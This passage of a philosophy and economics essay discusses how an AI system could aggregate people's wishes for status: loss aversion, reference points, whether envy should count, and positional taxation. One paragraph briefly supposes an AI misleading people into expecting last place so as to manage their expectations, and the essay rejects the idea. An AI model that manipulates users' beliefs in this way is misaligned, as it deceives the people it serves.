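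A level ranking does better on the test. Bostrom and Ord point out that for someone at the average, both a rise and a fall reduce equality, so a person who values equality can explain opposing both. But counting from the average is not neutral either. For any λ above 1, the sum is highest when everyone is at the average, so the method favours levelling before anyone asks A to E what they want. A designer who uses it has built in a preference for equality and cannot present the result as independent evidence for equality.

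One respectable way to answer the reversal test is to appeal to transition costs. Bostrom and Ord accept that the metric system is better than American units, yet they think it unclear whether the United States should switch, because the transition costs might exceed the benefits. Risk can also be a reason to keep the status quo, although they note that uncertainty favours it only if the expected harms of a change outweigh its expected benefits. If people feel pain when they fall in rank, that pain is a real transition cost.

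Their double reversal test is meant to take such costs into account. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they originally were. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd, so, they argue, taking the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

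The argument is weaker for status. Suppose a software fault makes the leading members of an online forum even more prominent, and the administrators compensate by featuring newcomers more often. When engineers repair the fault, prominence will be spread more evenly than it was at the beginning unless the administrators drop the new feature. Some people would see no reason to drop it, and by the logic of the test they should have welcomed it from the start. But recovering from brain damage harms nobody, whereas the leading members would lose prominence if the feature stayed, so it is not absurd for them to want the old arrangement back.

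A more fundamental reply is that a bias towards existing things can be reasonable. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. On this view, it need not be a coincidence that changes in both directions are bad, since the existing thing is lost either way. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel similarly argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He adds that theories which judge a preference only by the person's own desires have no good grounds for condemning this bias.

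However, Cohen's argument applies only to things that have value, and a ranking does not gain value merely by existing. A centuries-old order of precedence with its ceremonies might qualify, but a leaderboard that a company added to its app last month probably wouldn't, unless rankings are valuable in general. The formula −(λ − 1)*M* protects both equally, so someone who accepts Cohen's view has no reason to accept the formula as a statement of it.

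### Setting a temporary loss against a lasting gain

Bostrom and Ord remark that people bear transition costs once, while the benefits of a better state continue. The same idea can reconcile counting from a person's past rank with counting from the group average. A fall from a past rank presumably hurts less as people get used to it, but they can still compare themselves with the group average every day.

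Suppose that changes from a past rank are felt at full strength for two years and then not at all, and that comparison with the average counts one third as much as comparison with the past. With λ = 2, levelling A to E then has these effects:

| Year | Counted from the past | Counted from the average, at one third | Net | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
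| 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Levelling breaks even at the end of year six and is a net gain from then on. More generally, if changes from the past count for *T* years and comparison with the average has a weight of *w*, which is less than 1, the break-even point for complete levelling is

$$n = \frac{T}{w}$$

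Here *T* = 2 and *w* = 1/3, so the gains from levelling take six years to make up for the losses. If the memory of the old rank lasts five years instead of two, they take fifteen years. If the memory lasts two years but comparison with the average has a weight of one half, they take four.

λ does not appear in this formula. A higher loss weight makes the early losses larger and the later gains larger in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays where it is as long as λ is above 1 and applies equally to both comparisons. For this decision, a designer would learn more from finding out how long people miss an old rank than from another estimate of λ. The assumption that the feeling stops abruptly hardly matters. If it halves every year instead, the cost counted from the past is 3, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, which adds up to nearly 6, and levelling still breaks even during year six.

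Looking further ahead also removes most of the circularity. Moving from the level ranking to the hierarchy yields −4 a year for two years and −1 a year after that, so it is always a net loss. Over a long enough period, the level ranking is better wherever the group starts. But over five years, whichever ranking is already in place still comes out better, so the designer has to decide how far ahead to look. New members shorten the time before levelling produces a net gain, because those who join after the levelling have no old rank to miss but can still compare themselves with the average.

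The weak point is the assumption that the +1 a year continues. Rablen (2008), in *Relativity, Rank, and the Utility of Income*, built a model in which it would not. People in the model judge their income, *Y*, against a lower level *L* that they would call sufficient and an upper level *U* that they would call good:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{Y - L}{U - L}$$

Both levels depend on the person's current income and on their rank in the income distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The more extreme levels from the previous period also persist for a while. Once a person has settled at an income, their utility in the simple version of the model equals their rank.

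Suppose a person has an income of 100 and the middle rank of 0.5, and the gap between the two levels is half of income before memory of the past is taken into account. If their income rises to 120 and their rank to 0.7, their utility rises to 0.71 and then settles at 0.70. If their income falls to 80 and their rank to 0.3, their utility drops to 0.21, because they still measure themselves against what used to seem good, and then recovers to 0.30. At first the fall lowers utility about 1.35 times as much as the rise raises it, but the two changes are equal once the person adapts.

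A concern for rank, combined with memory, can produce temporary loss aversion. If people were like this, levelling would do harm at first and bring no lasting benefit, because the ranks add up to the same total however the system distributes them. Levelling has a lasting benefit only if being below the average keeps hurting more than being above it pleases.

### What people compare themselves with

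There is good evidence that people compare their income with what they used to earn. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used data from 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom, and found that losses of income affected well-being more than equal gains. Part of such a difference could arise without loss aversion, because the same sum of money matters more to someone who has less, but Boyce and colleagues found that this did not explain their result.

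Some evidence suggests that people also compare themselves with the average. In *Happiness and Loss Aversion*, Vendrik and Woltjer (2006) studied life satisfaction in a large German panel from 1984 to 2001, measuring each person's income relative to the average income of the people they were likely to compare themselves with. They tested whether the results followed the curve that Kahneman and Tversky had proposed for gains and losses in general, on which each further step away from the reference point matters less, in both directions.

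The German data fitted this pattern above the average but showed the opposite below it, where each further step down reduced life satisfaction by more than the one before. Vendrik and Woltjer call this loss aversion in a wide sense. The result held even when they allowed for severe distortions in how people use the satisfaction scale.

This changes the conclusion about partial levelling. Under the formula with a constant λ, tying A with B and D with E had no benefit. But suppose that the felt loss from being below the average is the square of the shortfall. D, who is one point short, then has a felt loss of 1, and E, who is two points short, has a felt loss of 4, for a total of 5. If they tie, each is 1.5 points short and the total is 4.5. Moving half a point from D to E is now worthwhile, even though no points cross the average. An aggregator that uses one loss weight for everybody below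 the average would not count this benefit.

Vendrik and Woltjer suggest that people far below the average suffer because they can't afford to take part in ordinary social life. If so, the harm comes partly from missing particular activities rather than from low rank itself. Making the activities cheaper might then do as much good as changing the ranking.

Surveys like these can't easily separate the effect of other people's incomes from everything else that differs between people. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, changed what people knew about others' pay without changing anybody's pay. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. The researchers emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, and surveyed all the employees a few days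 later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 20% to almost 50%. At one campus, 87% of those whom the email had prompted to visit the site said they had looked up colleagues in their own department.

Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, satisfaction with pay and work fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Nothing changed significantly among those who earned more than the median. The harm was concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter, which fits Vendrik and Woltjer's finding, and it was more closely related to people's pay rank than to the size of the pay gap.

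These averages include many people who got the email but never looked at the site. For those who looked because of the email, the effect could be up to 3.6 times as large. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the email made people slightly less likely to answer. A different email, about a website listing only the pay of top administrators, had a similar effect on response rates, so bad news about colleagues' pay probably did not cause the drop.

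Card and colleagues found that low-paid employees were disappointed to learn that their colleagues earned more. The researchers had considered that these employees might instead be pleased, taking the news as a sign that their own pay would rise. The disappointment is evidence that people care about the comparison itself. Because the survey came so soon after the email, we can't tell much from it about whether the disappointment lasts, but the researchers did find some suggestive evidence that more of the lowest-paid employees later left their jobs.

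The choice of comparison group also matters. When Card and colleagues compared each person with the median for the whole campus instead of the department, the effects on administrative and support staff became noticeably smaller. Among academics, satisfaction still fell clearly for those below the campus median and rose for those above it. Staff seem to compare themselves with people in their own department, while academics seem to use a wider group. An aggregator that measures everyone against the population average could therefore mistake losses for gains, or gains for losses, for many people.

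Past income and other people's income can both be reference points for the same person. Rablen cites a study by McBride that found signs of both in an American survey from 1994. None of this research measures how much each counts when the good is respect or a place in a ranking, so the one third in the example above is illustrative. A designer would have to estimate the actual weight for the group concerned.

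### Whether the extra weight on losses belongs in the sum

All these calculations assume that the aggregator should give losses extra weight if people do. Another view is that loss aversion is a mistake, like overestimating the risk of flying, and that a system serving people's interests should correct for it.

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, deal with this disagreement by building it into the model as a switch. A person chooses an amount *x* of some good and has *y* left to spend on everything else. Their welfare is

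$$U^* = u(x) + y + \pi\, v(x, r)$$

where *u* is the value of the good in itself and *v* is the feeling of gain or loss relative to the reference point *r*. The person always acts as if *v* counted in full. If π is 1, the feeling is a genuine part of their welfare. If π is 0, it is a bias that affects their choices but not how well their life goes. In the simplest version, *v* is zero for anyone at or above the reference point, and below it each missing unit costs an extra Λ. For someone who values every unit at 1, Λ is the same as λ − 1.

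Both formulas for A to E are also multiplied by π, so setting π to 0 makes both equal zero. A and B lose three points, D and E gain three, and the total does not change. A designer could also set π separately for each comparison. They might think, for instance, that missing an old rank is a passing illusion but being looked down on is a real harm. With the numbers from the break-even example, the choices are as follows.

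| Extra weight on falls from past rank | Extra weight on being below the average | Effect of levelling |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | −2 a year for two years, then +1 a year |
| Counts | Does not count | −3 a year for two years, then 0 |
| Does not count | Counts | +1 a year from the start |
| Does not count | Does not count | 0 throughout |

Reck and Seibold find that the case for some policies doesn't depend on whether loss aversion is a bias or part of welfare. One example is raising Germany's normal retirement age. Many people retire at this age for reasons that financial incentives don't explain. They seem to treat it as a reference point and feel that they lose leisure if they work beyond it. Raising the age by a year lowers the amount of leisure they expect. In the simple model, this makes them better off either way, because they feel less loss if that feeling is part of their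 welfare, and they choose better if it is a bias that was making them retire too early. By contrast, a large payment for retiring later may be justified if loss aversion is a bias, but it can do harm if loss aversion is part of welfare.

Something similar could happen with status. Suppose a firm lets its staff believe that promotion usually takes four years, when it usually takes six. Someone in their fifth year feels left behind and works every weekend to catch up. Correcting the belief spares them that feeling, which matters if π is 1. It also frees their weekends, which matters even if π is 0.

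The simple model, taken literally, implies that the retirement age should be as high as possible. By the same reasoning, an AI system should persuade everybody to expect last place. Reck and Seibold give reasons to stop well short of this. People might not believe an absurdly high retirement age, and they may also have a reference point for how much they can spend, which changes the result. With status, a system that lowers what people expect for themselves also cannot lower the average score of five people, which is 2 however they are ranked. Most people also wouldn't want an AI to manage their expectations by misleading them.

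Whether π should be 0 or 1 depends partly on whether losses really hurt more or people only expect them to. Reck and Seibold describe an influential study by Kermer and colleagues (2006), which found that people wrongly predict how painful a loss will be. They also cite later work, including brain research, indicating that the pain is real. Boyce and colleagues' results also support this, since they concern people who had actually lost income. Bostrom and Ord add that growing attached to what one has may be a fact about human emotions, no more irrational than liking chocolate. If so, an evaluator has to count the attachment but may still misjudge its strength. Bostrom and Ord also note that people tend to overestimate how long they will feel bad about an event, so a designer who asks A and B in advance how long they would miss their old ranks will probably get too high a value of *T*, and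 therefore too late a break-even date.

Another approach is to rely only on choices that don't depend on the reference point, without deciding what people's true welfare is. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say that a person *unambiguously* chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available. They distinguish the options from the conditions in which people choose, such as whether an option is labeled the "status quo". If the label changes which of two options someone picks, the rule doesn't rank them.

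Suppose B can have either one more point of rank or a better home, and values the home at *h* points before loss aversion is applied. With λ = 2, if B already has the rank, losing it counts as −2, so B will swap only if *h* is more than 2. If B already has the home, losing it counts as −2*h* and gaining the rank counts as 1, so B will swap only if *h* is less than 0.5. B therefore chooses the home whenever *h* is above 2 and the rank whenever it is below 0.5, whichever B starts with. Between those values, B keeps what B already has, so the choices give no guidance. In general, the undecided range runs from 1/λ to λ, so with λ = 1.3 it shrinks to about 0.77 to 1.3.

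A better estimate of λ would be useful here, unlike in the break-even formula. An aggregator can also apply the rule in practice by offering people the same trade from both starting points and acting on their answer only if it stays the same. Bernheim and Rangel prove that among rules that never overrule a person's choice, none settles more cases than theirs.

A designer who wants to settle more cases has to discard some choices as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want the reasons stated openly. For example, Yong, Pettit and Spataro's participants gave high valuations when thinking about losing status. A designer might discard those valuations as the product of a passing scare, or keep them on the grounds that the reminder made people notice what they stood to lose.

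Even a complete set of unambiguous choices would not resolve the conflict between people. If they care only about their own rank, A picks the hierarchy and E picks the level ranking, whichever is already in place.

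## Deciding whether wishes for superiority should count

A and E disagree because each cares about rank, so one way to end the conflict is to leave both wishes out of the count. The aggregator would then need no loss weight for rank and no reference point. Several philosophers and economists have defended this kind of exclusion, though their reasons differ and some don't apply to an ordinary wish to come first.

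### Reasons to leave a preference out

John Harsanyi, the economist behind the result about weighted sums, was a utilitarian, but he refused to count every preference. He rejected some as mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also disregards spurious preferences, such as a compulsive urge to keep washing one's hands, or a fashionable taste that someone pretends to have until they believe they really have it.

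Somebody may know exactly what winning is like and still want to win, so excluding uninformed preferences won't exclude every wish for first place. But Harsanyi also rejected antisocial preferences, however well informed, and Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner (2019) note in *Charity, Status, and Optimal Taxation* that envy was one of his examples. He argued that morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person's other interests, such as health and comfort, still count as much as anyone's.

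The philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion from the idea that everybody should count equally. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The swimmers' interests are then counted more than once. If people instead want a neighbour to have less, that neighbour's interests are given less than their full weight.

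Dworkin's argument applies to kind wishes as well as cruel ones. The economist Ng accepts this consequence and argues that social evaluation should ignore both malice and "non-affective altruism", meaning a concern for others that goes beyond its effect on one's own welfare. Russell's proposal, by contrast, removes only the negative attitudes. It is also unclear how Dworkin's distinction applies to "I want to come first", which is about both the speaker and everyone else. If an aggregator deletes the part about everyone else, nothing remains of the wish, because coming first means ranking above other people.

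In a 1986 essay, Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. A system can launder preferences before adding them up, or it can add up everything and then block bad results with rules. Suppose A would gain 3 units of welfare from seeing E humiliated, and E would lose 2. A plain sum favours humiliating E. A rule against humiliation would prevent that, but A's wish would still influence every choice the rule allows, such as whether E works at the front desk or in a back room. Laundering removes the wish's influence on both the humiliation and these other choices.

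Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* proposes giving sadism, pride and envy no weight, which is an exception to his principle that a machine should only realise human preferences. The exception also makes the machine's task harder, because he wants it to learn about preferences from behaviour. A man who objects to his neighbour's extension may envy the bigger house or may want daylight in his kitchen, and the objection looks the same in both cases.

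### Is wanting esteem like sadism?

Simple algebra shows why pride and sadism can look alike to an aggregator. Let *a* and *b* be how well A and B are doing, apart from any comparison between them. If A is proud, A's utility includes the gap between *a* and *b*, multiplied by the strength of A's pride, *p*. If A is a sadist, A's utility includes B's misfortune, multiplied by the strength of A's sadism, *s*.

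$$\text{proud: } a + p(a-b) = (1+p)a - pb \qquad\qquad \text{sadistic: } a - sb$$

B's welfare has a minus sign in both formulas. Dividing the first by 1 + *p* doesn't change any of A's choices, so a proud person with *p* = 1 behaves exactly like a sadist with *s* = 0.5. Either would give up £1 to make B lose £3. Economists have studied this behaviour with games in which players can destroy one another's money, and Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes this willingness to harm others at one's own cost as something like spite, envy or malice. Because different motives can lead to the same choices, economists can't tell from the games alone which of these it is.

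The formula assumes that a proud person wants a bigger gap however far ahead they already are, but many people who want status only want to be ahead. Someone who wants esteem also gains nothing from harm that nobody else hears about, because esteem depends on what other people think. A sadist can still enjoy that harm. A designer who wants to tell esteem-seeking from sadism should look at choices where the harm changes no ranks or where nobody else will find out about it.

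Harsanyi treated social status as an ordinary thing to want, listing it with money, success, love and respect as things people want in reality, and not just as pleasant illusions. He objected to hostility, which a wish to be well regarded need not involve. If only about half the value of extra respect depends on having more than others, as Anderson and Hildreth's survey suggests, an aggregator could exclude that half and there would still be good reason to help people earn respect.

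It would be odd to call the comparative half wicked, but there is a different reason to exclude it.

Total status is fixed, so if everyone values a point of status equally, leaving status out of the sum changes no decision. Leaving it out matters when people value status unequally or weigh losses more than gains. Earlier, a plain sum put A first because A cared most about status. Excluding status removes that advantage, which seems fair if one doubts that caring intensely about first place is a good reason to get it.

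Economists disagree about whether to count positional preferences. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, name Blackorby and colleagues, and Piketty and Saez, as more favourable to counting them. They also cite a survey by Weinzierl in which Americans were sceptical of redistribution based on envy, even when it would directly increase welfare. A system that asked people how to combine their preferences might therefore find that some people support excluding their own envy.

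### When envy is accurate

Excluding wishes for superiority would be easier to defend if envy were always a mistake, but Protasi argues in *The Things We Envy* that it can be fitting. She defines envy as a painful response to perceiving that one is worse off than a similar person in something that matters to one's sense of identity. On her account, envy is fitting when that perception is correct and the thing is worth having. Kant came close to saying that envy is always a mistake, since he thought that people go wrong when they measure their own worth against others.

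Protasi argues that people can hardly judge what is good without comparing. A tall child is one who is taller than average, and a father who would have seemed good enough fifty years ago might not seem so now. She also argues that some goods, such as honours and degrees from selective universities, consist partly in rank, while others, such as birdsong and the warmth of a fire, do not. She agrees with the many philosophers who doubt that status symbols, such as a luxury phone, are good for their owners.

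The point about judgement doesn't help much with aggregation. A doctor needs to know the height of other children to call one child tall, but no child becomes less healthy when the others grow. The point about honours and degrees is stronger, because the loss there is real. Even so, if E's envy of A is fitting, that means E lacks something good, not that a system should take that good from A. D'Arms and Jacobson, the philosophers whose defence of envy Protasi extends, accept that morality may forbid acting on envy.

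Her classification of envy is more useful to a designer, because it separates wishes that a single label would combine.

| Kind of envy | Main concern | What the person thinks possible | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulative | The good | Getting it too | Self-improvement |
| Inert | The good | Nothing | Sulking and resignation |
| Aggressive | The other person | Taking it away | Theft or sabotage |
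| Spiteful | The other person | Only spoiling it | Destruction |

Protasi's examples of inert envy include the envy that people who can't conceive may feel towards parents. People who feel this envy usually don't want anyone to lose a baby. A system that simply gave the envy zero weight would overlook their strong wish for a child, which has nothing to do with rank. The system should count a person's wish to have a good and exclude only a wish that someone else lose it.

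Envy of the rich is a harder case. Archer, Thomas and Engelen, in *The Politics of Envy*, describe Christopher Morgan-Knapp's argument that such envy is never fitting. Morgan-Knapp argues that someone who envies a rich person sees the gap between them as undeserved, but also as reflecting badly on their own worth. These beliefs conflict, because a gap that reflects on someone's worth is in some way deserved. Miriam Bankovsky replies that where wealth brings self-esteem and poverty brings shame, an undeserved gap can still damage a person's self-esteem. This reply doesn't show that the poorer person is worth less, but an aggregator could count the damage to their self-esteem without endorsing that belief.

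### Who draws the line

Politicians have long used the charge of envy to dismiss their opponents. Archer and colleagues quote Margaret Thatcher on "the politics of envy" and Winston Churchill, who called socialism "the gospel of envy". They also mention Robert Young's reply that resentment better describes what egalitarians feel. If a clerk complains that a colleague earns more for the same work, an aggregator that classifies the complaint as envy gives it no weight, but one that classifies it as a report of unfair treatment may investigate. People at the top of a ranking have an interest in having such complaints classified as envy. Archer and colleagues argue that economic envy can help people recognise injustice. If they are right, a system that filters it out loses evidence it needs.

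Heath (1988) raises a more general objection to Harsanyi's filters in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*. Harsanyi based his theory of justice on a theory of how people choose under uncertainty, but proposed to set aside choices that seemed to result from rashness or strong excitement. Heath considers this inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Whoever decides which choices are rash gains power over everyone else. This is more worrying when one company makes the decision for an AI system with millions of users.

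Counting every wish for superiority isn't neutral, since it gives first place to whoever wants it most. A designer can reduce the need for judgement by excluding wishes according to their content instead of their motive. If a clerk wanted to earn more than a colleague, the system would count the clerk's interest in higher pay but give no weight to the wish to be ahead, so it would never have to decide whether the clerk was envious. It would still need a separate principle of fairness, because the complaint "I earn less than she does for the same work" is also a comparison and would otherwise be ignored.

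### Changing the wish instead

Goetz objects to correcting people's values. He starts with a common reply to his puzzle, that people who want status really want something else it can bring. He answers that some people, given the chance to use their status for something else, prefer to go on having it confirmed, so status is a basic value for them. He asks how an AI that is allowed to re-educate these people would tell a false basic value from a true one.

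This is a good objection to an AI that tries to change what A wants, but it applies less clearly to one that only excludes the wish. A can still want first place and try to reach it, while the system doesn't count that wish as a reason to help. Similarly, a court that won't enforce gambling debts doesn't stop anyone from gambling. However, a system that ignores one of A's strongest wishes is not serving all of A's values, and if it runs much of A's life for years, the wish may fade for lack of support. Designers who rely on the distinction between changing a wish and excluding it should check whether excluded wishes do fade.

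People can also revise their own wishes. Fredericks (2018), in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, argues that people should try to have fewer exclusionary desires, those that logically can't be satisfied if anyone else gets the same thing. Wanting the highest marks in the class is exclusionary, unlike wanting top marks, which everyone could get. A person can often keep the goal and change only the reason for it, for example by trying to do well in a test to confirm that they understand the course rather than to beat their classmates.

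Fredericks argues in part that exclusionary desires and competition reinforce each other, and that competition is harmful. She cites research that links competition among students to cheating, and an experiment on saving in which people who learned how they ranked tended to save too little and ended up with lower lifetime earnings. This evidence counts more against some competitive arrangements than against every wish to win, and she accepts that her arguments are not conclusive.

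Her category would also be a poor filter for an aggregator because it includes the desire to be someone's only sexual partner, which has little to do with rank. A system that excluded everything in the category would disregard the wish for a monogamous relationship. Her view is easier to reconcile with Goetz's if it is treated as advice to individuals. An AI could help people become less competitive if they ask. But Fredericks also suggests educational programmes and incentives to reduce exclusionary desires across society, and Goetz's objection would fully apply if an AI introduced these without asking.

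Other writers want AI to interpret the values behind preferences without replacing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly calls for richer models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing wants. On this approach, the system treats an employee's request to be top of the sales board as evidence of what the employee values. The employee may want the manager to notice good work, which the system could arrange without moving anybody down the board. But the employee may also reply that the point is to win. If the system disregards this answer, it is correcting the employee's values instead of interpreting them.

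### Two ways to ignore status

"Ignoring status" can mean giving it no weight in the system's goal, which is a moral choice. It can also mean failing to account for how status affects what people do, which is a factual mistake that can do a lot of damage, as arms races show.

Suppose five people, A to E, are preparing for an exam that will rank them. They are currently tied, each with a status score of 2. Each has an AI assistant and can ask it to plan ten extra hours of study a week. Anyone who studies more than the others moves ahead of them, and each person values one point of status as much as eight hours of free time.

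Studying more raises A's score by two points however many of the others do it. The score rises from 2 to 4 if A alone studies more, and from 0 to 2 if the other four already do. A values two points as much as sixteen hours, and the extra study takes only ten, so A asks for the plan, and so does everyone else. Once the assistants have met every request, all five are level again with 2 points each, and each has lost ten hours a week.

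An AI that learned from this behaviour without a model of status would conclude that people value ten extra hours of study more than ten hours of free time. It would then offer them more study, and they would accept because they would again expect to gain two points from another ten hours. If they learn something useful, the loss is smaller, but the AI would still overestimate the benefit.

A system that models status but gives it no weight in its goal reaches a better result. It predicts that all five will ask for the plan and lose fifty hours between them, so it can propose that they agree on a limit. It also predicts that anyone who secretly breaks the agreement will gain two points, so the agreement needs a way to check that people keep it. The system that ignores status altogether can't explain why anyone would want the limit or break it.

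Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner's tax model also requires separating the preferences used to predict behavior from those counted in the government's objective. The government in the model wants to redistribute from people with high earning ability to people with low ability, but it can't observe ability, so an able person could work less and pass for someone less able. To prevent this, the government has to predict what able people will choose. This part of the model therefore uses people's true preferences, including their concern for status, even when the government leaves status out of its objective.

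### How spending on status harms others

The same reasoning works for spending. Suppose the degree of positionality is 0.4, which is in the middle of the 0.2 to 0.6 range that Aronsson and colleagues report from earlier studies. If *x* is a person's own spending and *x̄* is the average, the value of the spending is

$$0.6x + 0.4(x - \bar{x})$$

When A spends an extra 100, the average of the five rises by 20. A gains 60 from the goods themselves and 0.4 × 80 = 32 from moving up relative to the average, for a total of 92. B, C, D and E each fall by 20 relative to the average and lose 8. The group gains 92 − (4 × 8) = 60.

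If all five spend an extra 100, nobody's relative position changes and each gains 60. Of every extra 100 spent, 40 buys only relative standing, and one person's gain in standing is another's loss. If only A spends an extra 100 in a large group, A hardly affects the average and so gains almost the full 100, while the others together lose almost 40, a loss called the positional externality.

People who don't bear this cost will work and spend too much. Suppose A can earn £20 in an hour, and would value the hour at £15 as free time. A works and is £5 better off, but the extra spending costs other people £8, so the group is £3 worse off. A 40% tax would leave A with only £12 for the hour, so A would take the hour off. In general, the corrective tax rate equals the degree of positionality. An aggregator that can't tax can make the same correction by counting an extra £100 of spending across the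 group as worth £60.

This result depends on free time not being positional. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2009), in *Conspicuous Leisure*, find that comparisons of leisure offset the case for higher income taxes. In the simple example, if free time's degree of positionality is 0.2, the right tax is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. With the Costa Rican students' averages of 0.45 for income and 0.41 for holidays, it would be about 7%. A designer who measures the positionality of spending but not of its alternatives could therefore discourage work far too much.

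### Why opposed planners often agree

The argument for the tax has so far relied on counting relative standing, because the tax protects other people from losing it. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, compare a government that respects preferences for relative standing with one that does not. They find that the two often follow very similar rules for marginal income tax, the tax on each extra pound earned. In their simulations, tax levels and overall redistribution are often similar too.

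According to the 2017 version of *Paternalism against Veblen*, the rules are identical in the simplest case, where people compare themselves with the average, everybody is equally positional, and the government faces none of the problems of hidden ability described above.

The figure of 0.4 illustrates the reason. The planner who respects status wishes taxes A because each £100 A spends reduces other people's relative standing by the equivalent of £40. The planner who excludes those wishes doesn't count that £40 as a harm, but thinks A overvalues the spending, because £40 of the £100 of satisfaction A gets from it is satisfaction at being ahead. This planner sets a tax of 40% so that A behaves as if only the other £60 mattered.

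The agreement therefore depends on A caring about being ahead exactly as much as other people mind falling behind. The two are not equal when people differ in how much they care about position, for example when half the population has a degree of positionality of 0.2 and the other half 0.6.

| Person's degree of positionality | Tax if status wishes count | Tax if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
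| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |

The planner who counts status taxes everyone at 40%, because spending by either kind of person harms the same mixed population. The planner who excludes it taxes people according to how much they care about status themselves. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman report in the 2014 version of *Paternalism against Veblen* that the planners agree again if people compare themselves only with others of their own kind. Both would then charge 20% and 60%. Many of the Costa Rican students gave answers near 0 and many gave answers of 1 or above, which suggests that people can differ enough for this to matter.

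The planners can also disagree when people compare themselves with outsiders. In Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner's model, people compare their spending and wealth with those of others, some of whom live abroad, and a national government that respects status wishes counts only the harm to its own citizens. Suppose the degree of positionality is 0.4 for spending and 0.3 for wealth, and that fellow citizens account for half of the comparison in spending and 80% of the comparison in wealth. This government counts a harm of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 from spending and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 from saving, so it concludes that people save too much and taxes the income from savings. A government that excludes status compares 0.4 with 0.3, concludes that people spend too much, and subsidises saving.

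In the same model, national governments that exclude wishes for status have an incentive to choose the policy that is best for the world by their own standard, even when they act separately, while governments that count those wishes typically don't. An AI system that serves only one company's staff or one country's citizens is in a similar position. If it counts its users' wishes for status but not other people's, it has a reason to help its users get ahead of outsiders, and excluding those wishes removes that reason.

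How much a designer excludes can matter more than whether they exclude status. Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner studied gifts to charity, which people may make partly to appear more generous than others. In their simulations, the best subsidy for giving was quite similar whether or not the government respected status motives. When the government also disregarded the kinder motive of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving itself, the subsidy was much lower and sometimes became a tax. This is a reason to be cautious about excluding as much as Dworkin and Ng do.

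These results concern how much people work, spend and give, not who should hold which place in a ranking. The planners can disagree about that even in simple cases. A planner who adds up status wishes may put A first because A cares most, or refuse to level a hierarchy because falls in rank count double. The planner who excludes status is indifferent between all the rankings of A to E and has to choose on other grounds, such as the resources needed to maintain each ranking and its effects on people's work, health and income.

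## Keeping the existing ranking

If every ranking of A to E is equally good in itself, a designer may as well keep the existing one. A reader who replied to Goetz's puzzle proposed a version of CEV in which the AI would satisfy everyone's non-positional wishes as fully as it could, and keep the present order for every positional wish. All five people might get better health, longer lives and more free time, but none of them would change rank.

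The reader gave a political reason for keeping the existing ranking. People who now rank high may be able to stop anyone from building an AI that aggregates preferences, and they would lose their advantage if it gave everyone's wishes equal weight. Promising to leave their rank alone might win their cooperation.

People also make plans based on their current position. Someone with fifteen years' seniority at a firm may have turned down other jobs because of it, and can't accept them later if the firm abolishes seniority. This reason for keeping the ranking doesn't depend on loss aversion, so it would apply even at λ = 1. But it doesn't clearly favour freezing the ranking, because people also plan to rise. A junior employee who accepted a low salary in the hope of promotion loses out if the system permanently fixes everyone's position. Respecting people's plans seems to require keeping the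 rules by which they rise and fall, rather than each person's current position.

### Would a ruler accept equality?

Others in the discussion doubted that powerful people would need the promise. One argued that a middle-class person today probably lives better than a king in 4000 BC, and that if a very capable AI improved life further and added immortality, a ruler would gain from it even after losing power. Another participant guessed that 75% of people would say they would rather have been the king, but gave only even odds that the true figure was between 25% and 95%.

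They also argued about Kim Jong Il, then the ruler of North Korea. He kept the country closed even though opening it would probably have made him richer, which might mean he valued power more than wealth. But he already had imported cognac and about 20,000 films, so he had little comfort left to gain. A poorer ruler would be a better test, but such rulers are rare because anyone who controls a country can usually extract enough from it to live like a millionaire. His case doesn't isolate status either, since he may have kept power for his own safety. A dictator who steps down may go to prison or face revenge from the families of people he killed.

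Suppose A values a point of status at 1 unit. At λ = 2, complete levelling feels to A like a loss of 4 units. If the AI brings A more than 4 units of other goods, A is better off with both the AI and equality than with neither.

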